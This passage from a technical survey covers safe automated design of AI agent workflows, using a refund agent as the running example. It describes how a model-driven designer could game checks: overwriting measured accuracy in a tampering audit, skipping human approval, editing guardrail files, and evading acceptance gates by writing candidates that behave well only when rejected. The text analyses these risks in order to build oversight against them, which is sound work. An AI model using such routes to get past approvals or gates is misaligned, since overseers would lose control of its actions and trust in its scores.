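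The same gap affects agents that people design by hand. Developers often put part of an agent's configuration in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, and the rest in Python. *Agent-Native by Design* (2026) makes a similar complaint about frameworks, where neither the application's code nor the framework gives a compiler complete information. Liu ran a checker on YAML files from GitHub and manually reviewed 50 of the errors it reported. In 23 cases, the Python code or an environment setting supplied what seemed to be missing. Once the checker read the Python as well, the share of its reports that were correct rose from 54% to 96%. These figures measure false alarms, but not how often a faulty program has a clean graph, which is the greater risk for the refund shop.

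### Prompts, loops and the word "safety"

A faithful translation would still leave the inside of each step unchecked. Prompts are free text, and node substitution can change them in any way. If the designer rewrote the prompt of `decide` to grant every request, the step would still turn a `Case` into a `Proposal`. Programmer steps are riskier because the model inside them writes and runs new code for every problem, which the graph shows only as a single box. If that code could reach the payment service, it could pay a refund without going through `authorize`.

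The ban on cycles limits what a design can do. A refund agent may need to ask the customer for an order number, look at the reply and ask again. Without cycles, the designer has to copy the question step for each round, or the shop has to supply a single operator that handles the whole conversation. *Chat2Workflow* notes that Dify and Coze, two widely used workflow platforms, also represent workflows as graphs without cycles.

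Loops are risky because they can repeat costly or state-changing actions with no effective limit, a problem that *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) studies. But a language can limit loops without banning them. Liu includes a loop that runs at most $n$ rounds, and gives a computer-checked proof that it always stops as long as each model call and tool call does. The limit also caps the number of calls. With one model call and one tool call per round, 20 rounds can use at most 40 calls. A research agent that Liu tested with this limit used 15.

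When Liu's loop reaches its round limit, it passes on whatever it has. The shop should give an unfinished conversation its own type, so that it can go to a person but not to `decide`. The limit also doesn't prevent a loop from paying the same refund in two rounds.

*MermaidFlow*'s constraints concern only whether a workflow is well formed, although its full title includes the phrase "Safety-Constrained Evolutionary Programming". Its experiments cover maths and programming problems and include no harmful requests. The AFlow workflow that rarely refused such requests generated three answers and chose among them, which is a valid structure for a MermaidFlow graph.

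### Typed functions with interchangeable implementations

A typed design can be written as code instead of a diagram. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) build agents from interfaces. An interface looks like a Python function with an empty body. It has a name, typed inputs, an output type and a plain-language description of what the function should do. A person or a search then binds it to an implementation of the right type, which could be ordinary Python, a single model call, an agent that plans its own tool calls, or code that a model writes on the spot and runs in a sandbox.

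A search over bindings chooses an implementation and a model for each interface from a short list, looking for combinations that are accurate and cheap. If the refund agent had four interfaces with three options each, there would be $3^4 = 81$ designs, and the types would match in all of them. The shop could give `decide` several options and `authorize` only one, so that the search cannot change `authorize`.

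This approach fits easily into existing software because a bound interface works like any Python function. It also makes it easy to replace a model call with cheaper code. Kumar and colleagues had a model write Python replacements for individual model calls in 13 hand-built workflows. In 7 of them, at least one replacement passed their checks.

The types guarantee little about behaviour, however. A version of `authorize` that approves everything has the right type. The workflow that connects the interfaces is also ordinary Python, and two of Kumar and colleagues' methods let a model write it. On three tasks, both methods produced programs that never used the tools provided. Some of these programs were hundreds of steps long, and most worked well on new problems too. But a designer that can skip the tools can also skip `authorize`, so the shop should let the search choose bindings and keep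 the connecting code fixed.

### Types that record side effects

A step's type normally describes only its input and output, not its effects on the outside world. A version of `decide` that also called `issue_refund` would still take a `Case` and return a `Proposal`, so its type would not change. An effect type adds a list of the outside actions a step may take, such as reading an order or making a payment.

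*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains the idea with a calculator that runs programs written by a model. The type of these programs allows no outside effects, so if a user tricks the model into writing a program that deletes files and then computes a factorial, the type checker rejects it before it runs. An agent that does useful work needs some effects, so its developers define a small set of permitted operations.

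*Agint* (Chivukula, Somasundaram and Somasundaram, 2025) combines typed graphs with a record of side effects. Each step starts as plain text and can pass through five further stages: typed inputs and outputs, a formal specification, a function outline, a mix of fixed code and code that a model supplies, and finally code with no model in it. People can try out a workflow before all its steps are finished, which suits early drafts. While the workflow runs, Agint tracks changes to files, networks and databases so it can roll them back, and limits the run to a list of permitted tools.

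Agint's types would not protect the refund agent well. They cover only text, whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and lists of these, so a proposed refund and an approved one could have the same type. Rolling back a payment is also harder than restoring a file. *SkillEffect* (2026) notes that payments and emails need authorization, protection against repeats, and a protocol that either completes the whole transaction or compensates for it afterwards. Chivukula and colleagues have not yet tested Agint on established benchmarks.

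A team can also declare effects without adopting a new language. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels each tool with the kind of effect it has, the data it reads and writes, and whether repeating a call is harmless. A program then replays an agent's recorded calls and finds rule violations without a human or model judging them. In one set of tests, it counted 94 cases in which an agent deleted something or sent a message without confirmation. The rules refer to effects rather than particular tools, so the same rule works for a calendar and for a shop.

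Tan and colleagues designed their language, ETAS, with self-revising agents in mind, and it makes effects part of the program. Every tool, agent and workflow has a contract that fixes its input and output types and the effects it may have. The designer can rewrite the code inside, including how it builds prompts, selects tools and processes results, but cannot loosen the contract. The compiler checks each new version before it runs, and its error messages help the designer repair a rejected one. For the refund agent, the contract for `decide` would allow it to read orders and policies, and the compiler would reject any version containing code to make a payment.

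ETAS also lets a developer replace the real payment service with a simulated one without changing the agent. In most languages with effect types, an action that a simulation intercepts disappears from the step's list of effects. ETAS keeps a record of the request, so it catches a candidate that tries to pay without approval even when the payment is simulated.

Effects alone do not determine the order of events. Tan and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks for approval and then changes some files. Moving the change before the approval leaves all types and effects the same, so ETAS needs a separate ordering rule to reject that edit. The approval in their example returns only a yes or no, and the step that changes the files accepts unapproved changes. A separate type for approved changes, like `Approved` in the refund graph, would have blocked the edit without an ordering rule.

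The guarantees hold only if every outside action goes through ETAS, so they don't cover a tool that contacts the payment service by another route. The tests of its contracts are also small. In one test of six short programs, the compiler accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four faulty ones. In a separate experiment, five rounds of revision raised an agent's accuracy on 256 financial questions from 69.9% to 78.9%. Agents can therefore improve under contracts, but the experiment had no comparison run without them, so it doesn't show how much the contracts limited the improvement.

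## Choosing the building blocks and edits the search may use

A typed language specifies which steps can follow one another, but the shop still has to decide which steps exist and how much of a design the designer may change in one round. These choices also determine how much a person or a checker has to review.

### Counting the designs

Suppose the designer has seven steps to work with: `read_order`, `search_policy`, `check_history`, `decide`, `authorize`, `issue_refund` and `send_message`. It may only put them in a chain of up to five, and it may repeat them. Ignoring types, the number of possible chains is

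$$7 + 7^2 + 7^3 + 7^4 + 7^5 = 19{,}607$$

A checker that takes a hundredth of a second per chain would finish all of them in under four minutes. The shop could run it before the search begins and let the designer pick only from the chains that pass.

Many of the chains would fail. `issue_refund` appears in 10,277 of them, and `authorize` comes directly before every payment in only 1,004 of those. If the shop merges `authorize` and `issue_refund` into a single payment operator, the remaining six operators make 9,330 chains, none of which can pay without authorization.

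The count soon becomes unwieldy as chains get longer, with about 330 million chains of up to ten steps, even without branches or loops. Free text is a bigger problem. If the designer can write a prompt of any length for `decide`, the number of designs is infinite even for a chain with one step. A checker can still confirm rules about the order of steps, but it can't go through every possible prompt to find the ones that make the agent grant bad claims.

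Restricting prompts to an approved list makes the search space finite again. With 20 approved prompts, `decide` counts as 20 building blocks, and the shop has 26 in total. These form about 12.4 million chains of up to five steps, which the same checker could get through in about 34 hours. However, the designer can no longer write a new instruction for a failure it has just seen.

### AFlow's seven operators

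AFlow had the fewest findings in the tampering audit, and several later systems build on its operators. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFLOW*, took common techniques from earlier research and turned them into seven building blocks:

- Generate writes an answer or a piece of code.
- Format puts a solution into the required form.
- Review and Revise criticises a solution and then rewrites it.
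- Ensemble shows a model several solutions and returns the one it picks.
- Test runs code against test cases and asks a model to repair it if it fails.
- Programmer has a model write Python for the problem and runs it.
- Custom calls a model with a prompt that the designer writes.

In their general description of a workflow, each model call has four settings: the model, the prompt, the output format, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. AFlow fixes all of these except the prompt. Its search space is

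$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{AFlow}} = \{(P_1,\dots,P_n,\,E,\,O_1,\dots,O_n) : P_i \in \mathcal{P},\; E \in \mathcal{E},\; O_i \in \mathcal{O}\}$$

where $P_i$ is a prompt, $O_i$ is one of the operators, and $E$ is the set of connections between them. The designer writes $E$ as Python code. Zhang and colleagues chose code because simple graphs need complicated extensions to express conditions and parallel steps.

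AFlow searches this space with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of options and spends more effort on promising branches. Each point in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow, and the root is an almost empty template. In each round, the search picks a workflow to build on from the best ones so far and the template, with probability

$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

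where $n$ is the number of workflows to choose from, $s_i$ is the score of workflow $i$, $s_{\max}$ is the highest score, and $\alpha$ controls how much the scores matter. The designer then makes one change, such as adding an operator or rewording a prompt. The search runs the new workflow five times on the practice problems and records with the parent whether the change helped. If it returns to that parent later, the designer gets the list of changes that worked and failed. On school maths problems, for example, round 5 added a review step that altered answers without any further reasoning. Accuracy fell, and the path to the best workflow went through other branches.

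With $\lambda = 0.2$ and a choice of four workflows, the search has at least a 5% chance of starting again from the template. If a refund search worked this way, the template would also have to contain the approval step, because a new branch started from it would include nothing from the better designs.

### Why AFlow is only partly restricted

An AFlow workflow is a Python function that calls operators, but it can also contain other code. The designer's instructions suggest loops, conditions, and machine-learning techniques such as decision trees and clustering, none of which is on the operator list. The instructions also tell the designer to keep the graph's complexity to 10 or less and not to change the built-in operators' prompts. A team that depends on these limits needs a program to enforce them.

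The search may rebuild an operator's mechanism even after the operator is taken off the list. When Zhang and colleagues ran AFlow without predefined operators, it built structures resembling Ensemble and still beat the hand-designed workflows on school maths. So if a team removed Ensemble to avoid the drop in refusals of harmful requests, the search could recreate the same mechanism as a loop around Custom.

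*Composing Task-specific Agent Harnesses at Test Time with Reusable Primitives* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a model receives a starting graph and a catalogue of primitives (small ready-made control mechanisms). The model decides whether to change the graph and describes how to combine the primitives. A deterministic compiler, an ordinary program that always gives the same output for the same input, then assembles the chosen primitives. For the refund agent, such a compiler could add `authorize` whenever the model chose `issue_refund`.

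### One operator that runs generated code

The Programmer operator alone undoes much of the restriction. For each problem, it prompts a model to write a Python function called `solve` and runs the result. After three failed attempts, it outputs the word "error". The version printed in the paper runs the code in the same process as the workflow. Unless something outside the operator prevents it, this code can import libraries, open files and use the network. The operator stops waiting for an answer after 180 seconds, but the code can keep running.

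A chain with Programmer as its only step can therefore carry out any computation that Python can express. In one respect this is harder to control than full-code search, where a person or a checker can examine the harness code before the design goes into use. Programmer writes new code for every customer, after someone has approved the design. Isolation limits the damage this code can do, but the code can still return the wrong amount.

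The refund agent needs some arithmetic, for example when a customer returns two of three items bought with a shared discount. The shop could supply a `calculate` operator that accepts only numbers, percentages and the four basic operations. Claims that need more would go to a person. The agent would resolve fewer unusual cases on its own, but nobody would have to approve code before it has been written.

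### Experts, pools and models as authors

If experts write the operators, as in AFlow, each operator can have a clear purpose and a known author. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A²Flow*, object that experts have to design operators again for each new setting, and that nobody has shown AFlow's set to be close to the best possible. Repeating the work is a small burden for a shop with one refund process, but a bigger one for a company that wants agents in fifty departments.

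Another option is a pool of interchangeable modules. AgentSquare, a 2024 system, combines modules for functions such as planning, memory and tool use inside a fixed workflow template with rigid interfaces, according to Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSwift*. AgentSwift starts with pools taken from AgentSquare's code and lets the workflow vary too, so an agent is a combination of four parts:

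$$\mathbf{A} = (\mathbf{W}, \mathbf{M}, \mathbf{T}, \mathbf{P})$$

The four parts of the agent are its workflow, memory, tool use and planning. With four prepared versions of each part, there would be $4^4 = 256$ possible agents, few enough to check in advance.

AgentSwift's pools, however, grow as it searches. Its search can swap one part of an agent for another from the pool (recombination), adjust a part based on failures (refinement), or have a model write a new version of a part (mutation). Parts written by mutation join the pool, where later searches can use them, so an agent may end up with parts that were not in the pool when a team reviewed it. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents did worse without mutation, so closing the pool to new parts would probably hurt performance.

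Swapping the tool-use part can give the agent new access because that part includes $u$, the set of tools the agent can use. The shop could keep $u$ fixed and let the search vary only the instructions for using the tools.

AgentSwift reduces exposure to untested designs by using a small language model, trained on designs with known scores, to predict how well each candidate will do. Only the design that comes out best after all three operations runs on real tasks, which keeps many poor candidates from ever running. But the model predicts only task performance, so a candidate that skips approval could still get an excellent prediction.

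### Operators that a model extracts from examples

A²Flow has a model write all the building blocks, called operators, before the search begins. The model first turns a worked example for each practice case into small operators, then groups similar operators from different cases. Finally, it follows six separate lines of reasoning, each with three rounds of merging and rewriting, and combines the results into a final set.

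On a mathematics benchmark, the early operators included `MoneyRoundingOperator`, `FactorFinder` and `ParseStemLeafPlot`. Grouping them produced six broader operators, which the last stage reduced to `Analyzer`, `Processor` and `Validator`. The search then arranges these three as AFlow does, connecting them with Python.

The space is still broad with only three operators, because the prompt for `Processor`, "Process, transform and compute solutions through extraction, structuring and logical reasoning", rules out almost nothing. A reviewer could read `MoneyRoundingOperator` and test it on a few prices. Merging it into `Processor` shortens the list but makes it much harder to tell what the remaining operators will do.

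The operators' names can mislead too. In household tasks, `Validator` asks a model whether the work looks right. Adding it to one plan-then-act workflow cut the number of practice tasks solved from 10 to 5 out of 33. Zhao and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to the model relying on its own judgment when it needed feedback from the environment. With so few tasks, some of the drop may be chance, but a refund shop shouldn't accept an operator as a safeguard just because of its name.

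A²Flow automatically runs its operators in Python and has the model rewrite any that have faulty syntax or fail to run. This checks only that the code runs, so an operator that approves every refund would pass.

### Reviewing operators that a model wrote

If an AI system writes the operators, a person has to review them before the search starts. Otherwise the designer, or a similar model, would set the designer's limits. For the refund agent, the review would cover the following points.

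- **What the operator does.** The reviewer reads its code and prompt and tries it on awkward cases, such as a claim for 100.01 dollars.
- **What goes in and out.** Every A²Flow operator takes one piece of text and returns another, so the shop would have to add specific types such as `Approved`.
- **What it can reach.** This includes tools, files, customer data and other operators.
- **What the designer can still fill in.** A free-text field or a field for code can make a narrow operator very broad.
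- **What happens when it fails.** An operator that returns "error" as ordinary text, as Programmer does, leaves the next step to interpret it. A failed approval should stop the payment.
- **What it can do together with the others.** An operator that reads past orders and one that sends messages may both be harmless, but together they can send one customer's details to another.

Shared memory makes the last point harder to check. In A²Flow, each operator can use the outputs of all earlier operators, so the arrows in a workflow no longer limit what information reaches a step. The reviewer has to assume that any operator may see anything the agent has read.

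After the review, the shop should freeze the set and record a fingerprint of each operator's code, so that the search program can reject any operator that has changed. New operators would wait for the next review. A large set takes longer to approve, but the shop does this only once per version, whereas a full-code search produces new code to review in every round.

### Limiting which parts the designer may edit

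The shop can also limit the designer's edits, commonly by dividing the harness into components and listing the ones the designer may change. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps seven types of component in separate files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills, sub-agent settings and long-term memory. Middleware is code that runs between the model and its tools, and a skill is a set of instructions the agent loads when needed. The designer can write only in the folder that holds these files. The grader, the logs and the model's settings are read-only.

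Each edit has its own entry in the version history, so a reviewer can see exactly which lines changed and undo them. The shop can also send tool code edits to the payments team and prompt edits to the support team. For each edit, the designer must give the evidence, the suspected cause of the failure, and the tasks it predicts the edit will fix or break. A reviewer should not rely on these predictions, because in Lin and colleagues' main experiment the designer foresaw only about 11% of the tasks that got worse.

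A list of components limits where an edit can go but may do little to limit what the edit contains. In the same experiment, the agent's command-line tool grew to 1,364 lines. The whole change stayed inside an approved component, but a person would need a long time to read it. Lin and colleagues say their system lacks a complete set of guardrails.

The list can also include things the search should not be allowed to edit. One of the eight editable components in *Harness^2* (2026) is `guardrails.md`, a file of hard constraints for every task. In a refund search, such a file should be read-only, and the approval rule should be in program code anyway.

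*HarnessX* (2026) sets finer limits. Its harness has eight hooks, which are fixed moments in a run where the designer can attach code, such as before a model call or after a tool call. Each hook allows only certain changes. At the start of a task, for example, the attached code may change the system prompt, while at the end it may change nothing. After each piece of attached code finishes, the program that runs the agent raises an error if the code broke these limits. A reviewer can therefore tell from the hook what the new code was able to change.

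But the hook before a tool call allows changes to both the tool's input and its approval flag. In a refund agent built this way, new code could raise the amount after a person had approved it, or mark a payment as approved, without breaking any of the hook's limits. To prevent this, the shop would have to make both fields read-only for payments. *HarnessX* describes its edits as type-safe but not behaviour-safe.

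### Limiting how much each round may change

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits what an edit may be for as well as where it may be made. The designer first chooses a failure that recurs across several tasks. It may then change only what is needed in the harness to address that failure. Each edit comes with a short record of the failure, the changed part, the expected effect and the risks. A reviewer can compare the edit with its stated purpose, and would easily notice if a proposal to fix late-return errors also changed the payment loop.

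Self-Harness tests several edits separately and merges all those that pass, so the reviewer should also check the merged harness. For example, one edit might retry a slow payment and another might shorten the time limit, and with both in place the agent could pay customers twice.

A cap on the number of components changed per round, like Jiang and colleagues' limit of three, makes it easier to tell which change caused a failure. Because changes add up over many rounds, the shop should also compare each candidate with the last design a person approved, and stop for a new review when the total difference gets too large.

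The shop could also cap the number of lines added per round. With a cap of 50, ten rounds can add at most 500 lines, which one person can read in full. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe a system called RRSI (regularized recursive self-improvement), whose edit budgets shrink as the search goes on. They credit its limits on complexity with preventing bloated prompts. Shrinking budgets allow big changes early, when the shop knows least about the design, so the first rounds may need the closest reading.

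Small edits can still do serious harm. In the tampering audit's opening example, two lines overwrote the measured accuracy, and deleting the approval condition adds no lines. The cap should count deleted and changed lines too. It should also measure length in characters or units of code, since a designer can squeeze a long program into a few long lines.

### Mechanisms that nobody foresaw

A fixed list of operators or components is limited to what its designers thought of, so it could easily have left out part of the feedback mechanism that Hu and colleagues' search assembled for visual puzzles. Restricting the search to the wrong categories can also exclude the most useful edits. When Lin and colleagues tested the evolved components one at a time, the new tools, middleware and memory each helped, but the new system prompt made the agent slightly worse. A search limited to prompts would have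 missed all three improvements.

Limiting the size of edits creates a related problem. *HarnessX* warns that searches already tend towards small, safe changes, such as rewording a prompt, because these take little effort and usually pass the tests. Replacing the agent's whole control strategy takes a deliberate plan, and a tight limit could make it impossible in one round. The search may never make the replacement in small steps either if the intermediate versions score worse than the original.

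This objection is stronger in a new field, where nobody knows what a good agent looks like, than in a refund process whose steps the shop already understands. Even for refunds, the shop can make room for new ideas. The designer could propose a new operator, with code and examples, that the current search is not allowed to use. Or the shop could run a separate full-code search with invented customers and a fake payment service, and have its engineers turn any useful discovery into a reviewed operator. Both routes are slower than letting the designer use its idea at once, and the engineers may lose part of what made the original idea effective.

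## Checking a design before it runs

Approved operators and small edits can still produce a design nobody has seen before, so every candidate needs its own check. Because a static check analyzes the design without running it, it can cover branches that the practice cases never reach, such as a payment that times out during an unusually large refund. How much the check can establish depends on the language the design is written in.

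### Why no program can fully check arbitrary code

Suppose the designer works in Python and submits a harness with these two lines:

```
run(P)
issue_refund(500)
```

Here `P` can be any program. The harness pays 500 dollars without approval if `P` finishes, and never pays if `P` runs forever. A checker that always answered correctly could therefore work out whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Rice's theorem extends his result to all questions about a program's behaviour, except those that have the same answer for every program.

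Questions about a program's text can be easier to settle than questions about its behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can settle by counting. It also points out that safety is about what a system does. A check on the text is therefore useful only if the text reliably limits the behaviour.

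A restricted workflow language provides this link. If the software that executes a graph $G$ follows it faithfully, every run takes one of the paths in the graph:

$$\text{Runs}(G) \subseteq \text{Paths}(G)$$

The graph has a finite number of steps, so a program can search all of it, even if it contains loops. If no path leads to a payment without approval, no run can make an unapproved payment. The checker can still reject a harmless design, because a path may depend on conditions that never occur together. The shop accepts some false alarms in return for a check that always finishes and never misses an unapproved path.

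*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about AI systems in general. No procedure can verify every possible model, but developers can build systems from a finite set of operations with proven properties. The paper concludes that the guarantee should come from the architecture instead of a check on the finished model. For agent designs, the proof has to cover combinations of operators as well as individual ones.

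### Why no automatic gate recognises every improvement

An acceptance gate has to determine whether a candidate is better than the current design, which is harder than checking one rule. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can always do this correctly.

They treat an agent as a program and give it a very simple score. $J(p)$ is 1 if program $p$, given the input 0, finishes and outputs 1. Otherwise it is 0. A gate $V(p,q)$ looks at the current agent $p$ and a candidate $q$, always finishes, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. An ideal gate would have two properties:

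- **Soundness:** it accepts only improvements, so $V(p,q)=1$ implies $J(q)>J(p)$.
- **Completeness:** it accepts every improvement, so $J(q)>J(p)$ implies $V(p,q)=1$.

Suppose such a gate exists, and let $p$ be a program that outputs 0. Now consider a candidate $q$ that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

$$q(0) = 1 - V(p,q)$$

To do this, $q$ needs access to its own text, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is better than $p$, so the gate isn't complete. In the refund search, the equivalent candidate would contain a copy of the gate and handle refunds properly only if the gate rejected it.

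The argument uses a simple score for convenience, but it works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and ranks at least one program above another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also show that an easier task is impossible. No search procedure can always find even one improvement among the designer's proposals when one exists, even if it can read the designer's code.

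Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help. If such a gate erred at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could simulate every sequence of flips and take the majority verdict, and the theorem rules out that program. Hiding the gate makes the bad candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists, and a designer that sees enough accept and reject decisions can learn to predict the gate. The theorem doesn't cover human review, because a person is not a program of this kind, but people can still make mistakes.

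The theorem rules out only gates that have both properties for all programs, so useful gates are still possible. A gate can be sound simply by rejecting everything. A more useful sound gate accepts only candidates that come with a proof of improvement that a fixed program can check, but Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

### What time limits and a finite list restore

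Real searches limit the time spent on each test and the number of candidates. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The gate now gets a list of at most $B$ proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. It runs each candidate for up to $T$ steps and returns the first one whose bounded score is higher than the current agent's. This procedure always finishes, and if every proposal arrives in time, it finds a candidate with a higher bounded score whenever the list contains one.

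The trick from the proof no longer works because the gate needs more than $T$ steps to test the candidates. A candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself can't finish in time, so its bounded score is 0. Moser and colleagues have formalised all three theorems in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The restored guarantee covers only the bounded score, which can rise while the true score falls. Suppose an agent can solve all 20 of its tasks, but too slowly to finish any within the limit. Its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 20. An update that makes the agent fast at one task but unable to solve another raises the bounded score to 1 and lowers the true score to 19. After ten such updates, the agent solves ten tasks quickly and fails the other ten. The gate accepts every update, without anyone trying to game it. A refund agent could drift this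 way by closing easy claims faster while abandoning the complicated ones.

An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal this loss, which is separate from the statistical errors that build up when a gate accepts many candidates based on noisy scores.

A static check can avoid most of these difficulties because it tests a narrower property. A short program can determine whether a candidate's graph contains a path to `issue_refund` that skips approval, whereas judging whether the candidate is better depends on everything it might do.

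### Finding a payment without approval

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe a tool that answers this kind of question. It first extracts a graph from an agent built in one of four common frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's ADK). Each step gets a kind, such as tool, model call, router or human, and each arrow is direct, conditional, parallel or part of a loop. Agentproof then makes six structural checks:

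1. Every exit is reachable from the start.
2. Every step that is reachable from the start can reach an exit.
3. Only exits have no outgoing arrows.
4. Every arrow that leaves a router has a condition.
5. The graph contains a human step. In a stricter version, every path to a sensitive tool passes through one.
6. Every tool step names its tools.

If a check fails, Agentproof gives, if possible, a path that demonstrates the problem. In one of its examples, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Those emails would go unanswered without an error, and a test would reveal the problem only if it included a normal-priority email.

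The refund agent needs the stricter version of the human check. Agentproof ignores the conditions on arrows, so with a single payment tool it would also flag small refunds, which need no approval. The shop can avoid this by adding a second tool, `refund_small`, that rejects any amount above 100 dollars. Then only `issue_refund` counts as sensitive.

Now suppose that long-standing customers complain about waiting for approval. The designer adds a branch that looks at their history and pays them straight away:

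```
START --> read_order
read_order --> decide
decide --> route
route --> |100 dollars or less| refund_small
route --> |more than 100 dollars| human_approval
route --> |long-standing customer| check_history
check_history --> issue_refund
human_approval --> issue_refund
refund_small --> send_message
issue_refund --> send_message
send_message --> FINISH
```

This graph has a human step, so it passes the simpler version of the fifth check, and it also passes the other five. For the stricter version, the checker deletes `human_approval` and all its arrows, then finds what it can still reach from the start.

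| Arrows followed | Steps reached for the first time |
|---|---|
| 0 | `START` |
| 1 | `read_order` |
| 2 | `decide` |
| 3 | `route` |
| 4 | `refund_small`, `check_history` |
| 5 | `send_message`, `issue_refund` |

The checker has reached `issue_refund` without passing a person, so it rejects the design and reports the path:

`START → read_order → decide → route → check_history → issue_refund`

If the designer redirects the arrow from `check_history` to `human_approval`, the same search ends without reaching `issue_refund`, and the design passes. The result doesn't depend on `route` choosing correctly. If a model makes that choice and sends a 500-dollar claim to `refund_small`, the tool blocks the payment.

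A separate type for approved refunds would also have blocked the faulty arrow, but the path check works in frameworks that have no such types. Agentproof's graph doesn't track data, so the check can't confirm that the agent pays the amount the person approved. It also can't show whether the person said yes, so the shop has to build `human_approval` to end the run after a refusal.

### Checking the order of events

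Some mistakes depend on the order of steps or on how many times a step runs. Suppose the repaired design gets a `wait` step for payments that time out, with one arrow from `issue_refund` to `wait` and another back. The design still passes the path check, because every path to `issue_refund` goes through `human_approval` first. But the agent can now pay the same refund twice after one approval.

To catch this, the checker needs to remember whether there is an unused approval. A small state machine can do it:

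| Current state | After `human_approval` | After `issue_refund` | After any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Approved | Violation | No approval |
| Approved | Approved | No approval | Approved |

Agentproof combines such a machine with the graph and explores pairs, each made up of a step and the state of the machine just before that step. In the refund graph, the search runs into trouble here:

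1. `human_approval`, with no approval
2. `issue_refund`, with an approval, which the payment uses up
3. `wait`, with no approval
4. `issue_refund`, with no approval, which is a violation

Eleven steps and three states make at most 33 step-state pairs, so the search always finishes even though the graph has a loop. The search would miss the same retry if the designer put it inside the code of a single step.

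Developers don't normally write these machines by hand. Agentproof translates rules into them from a small language with seven forms. A rule can forbid an event, require one event to continue until another, or require one event to follow another, with or without a limit on the number of steps. It can also require a chain of events, or join two rules with "and" or "or".

However, the language has no form for "only after", so it can't express the refund rule. One published rule for software deployment is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which requires approval after the deployment. The state machine given for this form reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs before any approval, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval would pass. The shop would have to use the path check or add its own state machine, like the one above.

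### How well Agentproof works

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, each with 5 to 12 steps. It found structural defects in five, including two dead ends and a brainstorming workflow whose agents take turns forever. None of these findings was a false alarm. Some typical mistakes were built into the workflows on purpose, so the results don't show how common such defects are in real agents.

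Ten workflows had no human step. Xavier and colleagues report one false alarm and a precision of 0.75 for this check, meaning that three quarters of the clear-cut findings were correct. Three findings were therefore correct, and the other six must be among those they call arguable, where a human step may or may not be necessary. These results are for the simpler version of the check. The researchers report no error rate for the stricter version that the shop needs.

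They also wrote 15 rules about the order of events and compared the static check with ten random simulated runs of each workflow. The static check found every problem that appeared in the runs, plus one missing review that happened not to come up in any of them. They did not measure how many false alarms come from paths that the real conditions would never allow.

The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps, which is fast enough for a search to check every candidate.

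Agentproof is weaker at extracting the graph. In 27 small test programs it found all the steps and arrows, but in LangGraph it recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would miss a human step called `manager_review` and raise a false alarm. The opposite error is worse in an automated search, because the designer chooses the names and could get a model step accepted as human by calling it `human_check`. The shop should mark human steps in its own list of operators, which the designer can't edit. If the designer already writes its designs as graphs, the shop can check those directly and skip the extraction.

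The checker also has to be out of the designer's reach. Xavier and colleagues assume that it runs in a protected build system that a workflow's author can't change. They haven't tested whether a determined attacker could write a harmful workflow that passes all six checks.

### What Lean4Agent proves and assumes

A path check identifies each step only by its name. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-layer system that also describes what each step needs and what it should achieve, and uses Lean to check that the steps fit together.

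The structural layer checks the graph and its variables. For example, it confirms that a step reads only variables that an earlier step has written. In one faulty workflow, four searches run in parallel and a later step is meant to merge their results, but no step collects them from the parallel branches, so the merging step would have nothing to read. Proving such properties requires no assumptions about the model.

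In the semantic layer, each step has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. Lean checks that every step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps have established. In the refund agent, `decide` could have the precondition that the case file contains the return rules, and `search_policy` could have the postcondition that they have been added. If the designer deleted `search_policy`, the types would still match, because that step takes a `Case` and returns a `Case`. The semantic check would fail, because nothing else supplies the rules.

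This layer relies on an assumption called LLMExec. For a step $v_i$ with preconditions $\text{pre}_i$ and postconditions $\text{post}_i$, it states that

$$\Pi \models \text{pre}_i \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \Pi' = \text{LLM}(v_i,\Pi) \text{ such that } \Pi' \models \text{post}_i$$

where $\Pi$ is the situation before the step and $\Pi'$ a situation after it. In words, if a model step gets what it needs, it can do its job. The proof therefore shows that the plan is consistent, provided that each model call succeeds. If a postcondition of `decide` is that the amount follows the return rules, Lean takes this for granted and doesn't check it.

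The third layer checks recorded runs to see whether the assumption held. Lean and ordinary programs check the conditions that code can express, such as whether a file exists. A language model judges the rest, such as whether there is enough evidence that a software fix is complete. This layer can't prevent a failure, but when a run fails, it looks for the step that didn't meet its conditions.

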